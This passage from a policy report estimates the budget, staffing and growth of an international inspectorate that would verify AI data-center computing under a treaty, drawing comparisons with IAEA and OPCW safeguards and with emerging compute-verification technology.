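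| Spending before regular visits begin | Amount | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and training | $58 million | Half a year's pay per inspector; $30,000 for hiring, moving and courses for each of 920 staff |
| Baseline visits | $94 million | $490,000 at larger sites; $166,000 at smaller ones |
| Cameras and other equipment | $178 million | $1.1 million at larger sites; $273,000 at smaller ones |
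| Headquarters for 22 months | $208 million | Full strength from the first day |
| **Total** | **$538 million** | |

Twenty-two months of normal operation would cost about $458 million. The start-up period would cost only $80 million more because inspectors would make baseline visits instead of regular ones. The start-up spending also covers equipment that lasts several years, so the inspectorate would then spend less than the yearly estimate until it had to replace the cameras.

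The schedule is optimistic. Belfield notes that the IAEA and its members did not agree on the model inspection rules in INFCIRC/153 until thirteen years after the agency's founding. An AI inspectorate could copy some of those rules, but negotiators would still have to settle what inspectors may see in each kind of data center. Once the inspectorate had hired its full staff, each month of delay would cost about $15 million in salaries and headquarters expenses.

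Random checks could start much sooner, since they need only six inspectors and no permanent cameras. An inspectorate could run them in its first year while training a larger staff. Permanent presence would avoid the surge in travel, because resident inspectors could complete the baseline at their own site in about 18 working days. But recruiting and training 1,140 resident inspectors would cost about $148 million.

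### State contributions or operator fees

The IAEA and OPCW get nearly all their money from member states. States' assessed contributions make up €439.0 million of the IAEA's €445.7 million regular budget for 2026, while payments recoverable under safeguards agreements bring in about €1.5 million. The OPCW's 2026 budget includes €80.0 million in assessed contributions and about €0.25 million in reimbursements for inspecting chemical weapons and former weapons factories.

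This keeps inspected companies from paying their inspectors, but it leaves the inspectorate dependent on governments. For 2026 and 2027, IAEA members rejected a 3.8 percent yearly adjustment for rising prices, which removed €51.0 million from the proposed budget for the two years. The OPCW had €3.4 million left over from 2023, about a tenth of its yearly verification budget. Such balances have come mainly from dues that arrived too late to spend that year, and late dues can't pay for inspections the agency has already canceled.

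Operator fees could match an inspectorate's income more closely to its work. The sites above the threshold have about 31 million H100-equivalents, so a fee of $8 per H100-equivalent per year would raise the $250 million. The example campus would pay about $2.2 million, which it earns in a little over three hours at current rental prices. Its inspections and share of headquarters costs would come to about $1.5 million. An average smaller site would pay about $250,000 toward inspections that cost about $410,000. Owners of big campuses would therefore subsidize smaller operators, who would find the full cost harder to afford.

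The fee would give operators little reason to hide chips, because an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars would add perhaps $20 or $30 a year to the bill. Companies might still object, since four of the five big investors that Quiroz-Gutierrez discusses spent more on infrastructure and other investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in. But companies that large would care more about the precedent of paying an international inspectorate than about the money.

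If an international agency charged operators directly, it would need states to enforce payment, and an operator could threaten to withhold its fee during a dispute. It would be better for each state to owe the inspectorate a contribution based on its declared computing capacity and to recover the money from operators under its own law. Operators would still bear the cost but would have no say over the inspectors' budget. The United States would owe most of the money because it has most of the capacity, which could make it hard to get Congress to approve the formula.

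### The number of visits is also a political choice

The number of inspections a treaty allows may depend little on technical calculations. In 1963, governments disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Inspections would have helped settle doubtful cases, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. But both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and War on the Rocks notes that neither came from a technical expert.

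Under an AI agreement, making seven visits a year to large campuses instead of three would cost the inspectorate another $456,000, which would hardly affect its budget but would matter for detection. If the United States had 215 declared sites and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give each site a 1.4 percent chance of inspection in a year, and seven would give it a 3.3 percent chance. If inspectors chose only among the 35 largest sites, the chances would be about 9 and 20 percent.

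Governments would bargain mainly over access. Two governments that wanted only early warning of large training runs might accept fewer visits than if they wanted to enforce a strict ban.

Even the IAEA's more technical method, which sets a detection target for each possible route to a bomb, leaves room for such choices. The IAEA says its revised method had little effect on the number of field activities, which was consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. An AI inspectorate that received $100 million instead of $250 million could likewise lower its detection targets until the visits fit the budget. It should publish the chance of detection along with the number of visits, so that its members know what they have given up.

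## How the cost grows as data centers multiply

By the end of 2030, regular visits to every AI data center above 10,000 H100-equivalents could cost about $1 billion a year, four times the estimate for today. Baseline visits to new halls could add almost $300 million. AI computing capacity would grow about 21 times over the same four years. The cost of inspection would grow more slowly because inspectors count racks and chips, and each generation of chips does more calculations than the last. Hiring and training enough people may be harder for the inspectorate than paying them.

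### Growth in size and growth in number

Since 2024, the record for power at a single AI data center has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the record for computing capacity by a factor of 3.3, according to Epoch AI. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and their power use about doubled each year. Epoch AI expects the computing record to rise from 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, though construction could run late.

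The world total is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the AI chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the total computing capacity of those sold a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The number of chips grows more slowly than their combined computing capacity. The chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the capacity it shipped doubled. Inspectors have to find and check each chip whatever its speed, so their workload depends on the number of chips.

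No comparable growth rate exists for the number of data centers, so any projection of that number is partly a guess. Epoch AI's list grew from 86 sites in September to 99 in December, but its staff were adding existing sites as well as new ones. The largest site's capacity is growing faster than the world total, which suggests that much of the growth comes from bigger sites.

### Three cases for 2030

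| | Slow | Middle | Fast | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in power used for AI | 2.5 times | 5 times | 9.4 times | Derived below |
| Growth in computing per watt | 4.2 times | 4.2 times | 4.2 times | Epoch AI's two records, continued for four years |
| Growth in computing capacity | 10 times | 21 times | 39 times | Product of the rows above |
| Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 680 | 960 | 1,320 | 430 today; growth assumed |

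The fast case assumes that chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The installed total would eventually grow at the same rate, and four years of that growth would multiply capacity by 39. Because chips would also become more efficient, power demand would rise only 9.4-fold, to about 320 gigawatts for the computers alone. That is 29 times New York City's peak demand, and utilities would struggle to supply it by 2030.

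The slow case starts from the International Energy Agency's projection that all data centers will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Quartz (2026) reports. AI data centers probably use about 270 terawatt-hours a year now, since Epoch AI finds that sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. If other data centers also use about 270 terawatt-hours and their use doesn't grow, AI data centers could use the remaining 675 terawatt-hours in 2030, 2.5 times as much as today. The middle case is the geometric mean of the other two.

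All three cases assume that growth comes equally from more sites and larger ones. In the middle case, the number of sites and the average power use per site would each multiply by 2.24.

### Four ways the bill could grow

How much the bill grows depends on how the work at a site changes as the site gets bigger. Four simple rules cover most of the possibilities:

- A fixed cost per site, however large it is.
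- A cost that rises with the square root of a site's computing capacity, as the IAEA's treaty limits do for plutonium plants.
- A fixed sample of 299 accelerators per site, while the rack count, floor plans, records and cameras grow with the number of racks.
- A fixed total of 1,000 visits a year, with no extra cameras and no extra time per visit.

The table applies each rule to the $250 million estimate for today's 430 sites. The last two columns assume that a bigger site has more racks of the same kind.

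| Rule | Twice as many sites | Ten times as many sites | Sites twice as large | Sites ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per site | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| Square root of capacity | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $354 million | $791 million |
| Fixed sample | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $414 million | $1.7 billion |
| Fixed visits | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |

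If the inspectorate makes a fixed number of visits a year, it saves money by visiting each site less often. It would average 2.3 visits per site today, 1.2 with twice as many sites, and 0.23 with ten times as many. In the last case, it could visit at most 23 percent of sites in a year.

A fixed sample saves less than it seems to, because the sample and meetings take only 80 of the 176 hours at the example campus. The other 96 hours grow in proportion to the size of the campus. A campus twice as large takes 80 + 192 = 272 hours, and one ten times as large takes 1,040 hours, or 130 inspector-days. At the smaller sites, the estimate assumes that 22 of the 94 hours grow with the site. Cameras add the most to the cost, because each new aisle needs its own.

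Applied to the 2030 cases, the rules give these yearly totals:

| Rule | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per site | $395 million | $559 million | $766 million |
| Square root of capacity | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Fixed sample | $546 million | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Fixed visits | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Average visits per site under fixed visits | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

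The fixed-sample rule is the most realistic for a chip count, because it follows from the tasks inspectors would do. It also depends least on the guess about how many data centers there will be and how large. Under this rule, the bill would be about $900 million if the fivefold growth in power came entirely from bigger sites, and $1.25 billion if it came entirely from more sites.

The square-root rule gives a higher figure because it is based on the number of H100-equivalents, which rises even when an operator replaces old racks with the same number of new ones. If it were based on megawatts instead, the rule would give about $840 million in the middle case. Negotiators who copied the nuclear formula would have to choose the unit carefully.

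Operators could afford the $1 billion more easily than today's bill. A fee on computing capacity would fall from $8 to about $1.60 per H100-equivalent, because capacity would grow faster than the cost of inspections.

But inspections with the same sample would also become less strict. One percent of the example campus is about 2,800 H100-equivalents today. If the campus grew like the average site in the middle case, one percent would be about 26,000, and a sample of 299 would be no more likely to detect that much missing computing than it is to detect 2,800 today. To keep detecting 2,800 missing H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to check several times as many chips.

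### Work that a count of sites leaves out

Large data centers open in stages over months or years, according to Epoch AI, which forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first part in March 2026 and the rest by September 2027. Each new hall needs a baseline visit, in addition to the regular visits to halls already running.

Baseline work on new halls could be the largest extra cost. In the middle case, data center power grows by about 50 percent a year, so the first year adds halls with half as much power as all of today's. If baseline work grows with power, those halls would take about 10,200 inspector-days, two-thirds as many as a year of regular visits. In 2030, new halls would take about 34,000 inspector-days and cost $285 million, including headquarters costs.

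Inspecting replacement chips takes less time. Assuming accelerators last five years, the example campus replaces 20,000 a year, in about 278 racks. Reading the new racks electronically takes six inspector-days. Inspectors would also need to confirm where the old accelerators went, because an operator could report them as scrapped and send them to a secret site.

Inspectors may also need to visit sites under construction. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must give the IAEA a new plant's design as soon as it decides to build, according to *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025), a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Inspectors then check the plant against the design before it opens and periodically afterwards. These checks made up 676 of the agency's 3,136 field activities in 2023, or 22 percent. If design checks made up a similar share of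 data center inspections, they would add considerably to the number of visits, though many could be short.

Inspecting more countries would also take more preparation. According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries. Findlay notes that the IAEA needs more preparation in a state it has never fully inspected than in one with existing plants. If each additional country needed a full-time lawyer, analyst and liaison officer, 20 more countries would cost $12 million a year at $200,000 per person. That is a small part of the total, but negotiations with these countries could delay the first visits.

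A threshold fixed at 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover smaller buildings as chips improve. That much computing needs about 9.5 megawatts today, but would need only 2.3 megawatts with chips that did 4.2 times as much computing per watt. The roughly 260 existing sites between five megawatts and the threshold would all cross it once they switched to those chips. Inspecting them would add about $107 million a year at today's cost per site. Raising the threshold to about 42,000 H100-equivalents would avoid this, but undeclared sites could then hold four times as much computing.

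### How nuclear safeguards coped with a flat budget

The IAEA's experience shows that workload can grow much faster than the number of sites. From 2012 to 2023, the number of facilities and other locations under safeguards rose by 4 percent, from 1,317 to 1,367, according to figures in Findlay. Field activities rose by 20 percent, from 2,623 to 3,136. Inspections increased from 1,962 to 2,324, and visits to look for undeclared activities more than doubled, from 57 to 136.

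Between 2019 and 2023, the safeguards budget grew by 12.5 percent while prices in the euro area rose by 17.6 percent, so the budget's purchasing power fell by about 4 percent. Findlay reports that the agency increasingly has to leave inspection-related posts empty because it cannot pay for them with voluntary contributions or fill them with staff on loan from governments.

The IAEA saved some work by changing its rules. In states where it finds that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can apply lighter checks, called integrated safeguards. For spent fuel at power reactors, this can mean checking once a year instead of every three months. Seventy states were under integrated safeguards in 2023. In IAEA data since 1980, inspector-days tended to fall as more states qualified, after allowing for other changes in the agency's work.

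An AI inspectorate would have trouble copying this method. The IAEA usually needs several years of closer scrutiny before it can reduce its checks on a state. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing and would be reluctant to accept lighter checks on each other.

Findlay projects that the large reactors now under construction in states without nuclear weapons would add about 20 facilities to the IAEA's workload by the early 2030s, plus seven in India. Together, these equal less than 4 percent of the 724 facilities under safeguards in 2023. A surge of small modular reactors (compact units meant for factory production) could add far more, but Findlay expects it no earlier than the 2030s.

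He gives no cost estimate and says the IAEA cannot produce one, because nobody knows which designs states will build or where. He concludes that the agency has time to prepare but could not absorb a large expansion without more money, which he thinks its members are unlikely to provide. Developing countries also expect any increase in safeguards spending to be matched by a similar increase in technical assistance, so when inspections increase, members pay for more assistance as well.

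An AI inspectorate would have much less time to adapt to growth than a nuclear one. In the IAEA's high projection, nuclear capacity reaches 2.5 times today's level by 2050, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If its budget rose only with inflation, the AI inspectorate would soon have to adopt the fixed-visits rule.

Findlay suggests that states planning their first reactors, and the companies building them, contribute to a fund for the initial safeguards work. This idea would suit data centers well, though an AI agreement could charge a compulsory opening fee instead. The baseline visit and equipment cost about $1.6 million at the example campus, and a fee of that size would bring in money as new sites opened.

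### Whether remote monitoring can replace visits

In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. This finding measures how often treaties combine international inspection with remote monitoring, but not how many visits the monitoring replaced.

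In 2010, the IAEA credited remote monitoring with saving about 277 inspector-days, around 3 percent of the roughly 9,500 it probably used in 2023. Integrated safeguards are associated with fewer inspector-days, but the same data show no such drop as remote data connections increased. Inspectors may have used the saved time for other work at the sites.

For data centers, the savings would depend on where the cameras go. In the $250 million estimate, visits cost about $74 million a year before headquarters costs, and equipment costs $62 million. Even if the cameras halved the number of visits, they would save only about $37 million a year. The reason to put cameras in every aisle is that they record what happens between visits.

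A cheaper system could pay for itself at large campuses. Fifteen cameras at the gates and doors, with seals and a data link, would cost $135,000 a year at the example campus. If this equipment allowed two visits a year instead of four, it would save $228,000. At a smaller site, dropping one of two visits would save only $59,000, less than the $107,000 the equipment would cost.

Upkeep also needs steady funding. According to Findlay, the IAEA's 2025 budget left €10.3 million of the work on providing and servicing instruments without regular funding. If an AI inspectorate cut visits because it had cameras, and then couldn't afford to repair them, it would be left without working cameras or the visits they replaced.

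The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that cameras and visits don't show what the chips calculated unless inspectors have special tools. Technology that verifies workloads (the computing jobs that chips run) would therefore mostly add a new kind of check. It would replace visits only if an agreement focused more on how chips are used than on where they are.

In late 2026, this technology is not ready for an agreement to rely on. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent Nvidia chips, can support credible claims about a calculation without revealing the data. The Oxford group considers it usable now for less sensitive work on a limited scale, but thinks highly sensitive work first needs serious investment in data center security. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many verification technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

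*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that could work with existing chips. Devices on the network record evidence of what the chips are doing, and the operator stores the details. The inspectorate later picks a random part of the record, and the operator enters it into a secure system that discloses only what the two sides agreed on in advance. Repeated calculations and cross-checks are meant to expose tampering, so neither side has to trust the equipment, except for some analog parts that both can inspect. The design still relies on physical monitoring to protect the equipment, so inspectors would have to visit. A commenter in the online discussion recommends starting with models that answer users' queries, because methods for verifying training are not ready.

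The research community is small but active. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people and describes the field as just beginning. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Their interest makes progress by 2030 plausible, but a budget for the next two or three years should assume that remote monitoring will replace few visits.

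### Why hiring could limit growth

In the middle case with a fixed sample, regular visits in 2030 would require about 1,000 inspectors, compared with 307 for today's sites. Baseline visits to new halls would require another 680. Each inspector is assumed to spend 50 days a year at sites, as before.

To grow from 307 to 1,000 inspectors in four years, the inspectorate would have to expand by 34 percent a year. If it also limited inspectors to seven years of service, as the OPCW normally does, it would have to replace another 14 percent annually. Each year it would then hire almost half as many inspectors as it already had, and more than a third of its inspectors, or about two in a typical team of six, would be in their first year.

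Higher pay would attract more applicants, but it wouldn't shorten a six-month training course, speed up security checks, or quickly produce engineers whom both the United States and China trusted. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it began verifying the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It created an office of more than 250 people, mostly by moving them from other safeguards work, where it did not permanently replace them.

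Resident inspectors would make better use of scarce staff at large campuses, because they spend 185 days a year at sites, compared with 50 for visiting inspectors. By 2030, four visits to an average large campus would take about 160 inspector-days, which is less than one resident provides. Two residents could serve two neighboring campuses and work as a pair when a task required it. Using residents would reduce the number of recruits needed, though residents might grow too close to the operators.

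The inspectorate could also hire in advance if states declared data centers at the start of construction and released the money for inspectors a year before the sites open. Large data centers take 18 to 36 months to build, according to Quartz. If recruitment starts when construction does and takes six months (an assumption), and training takes another six, the inspectors would be ready before the site opens.
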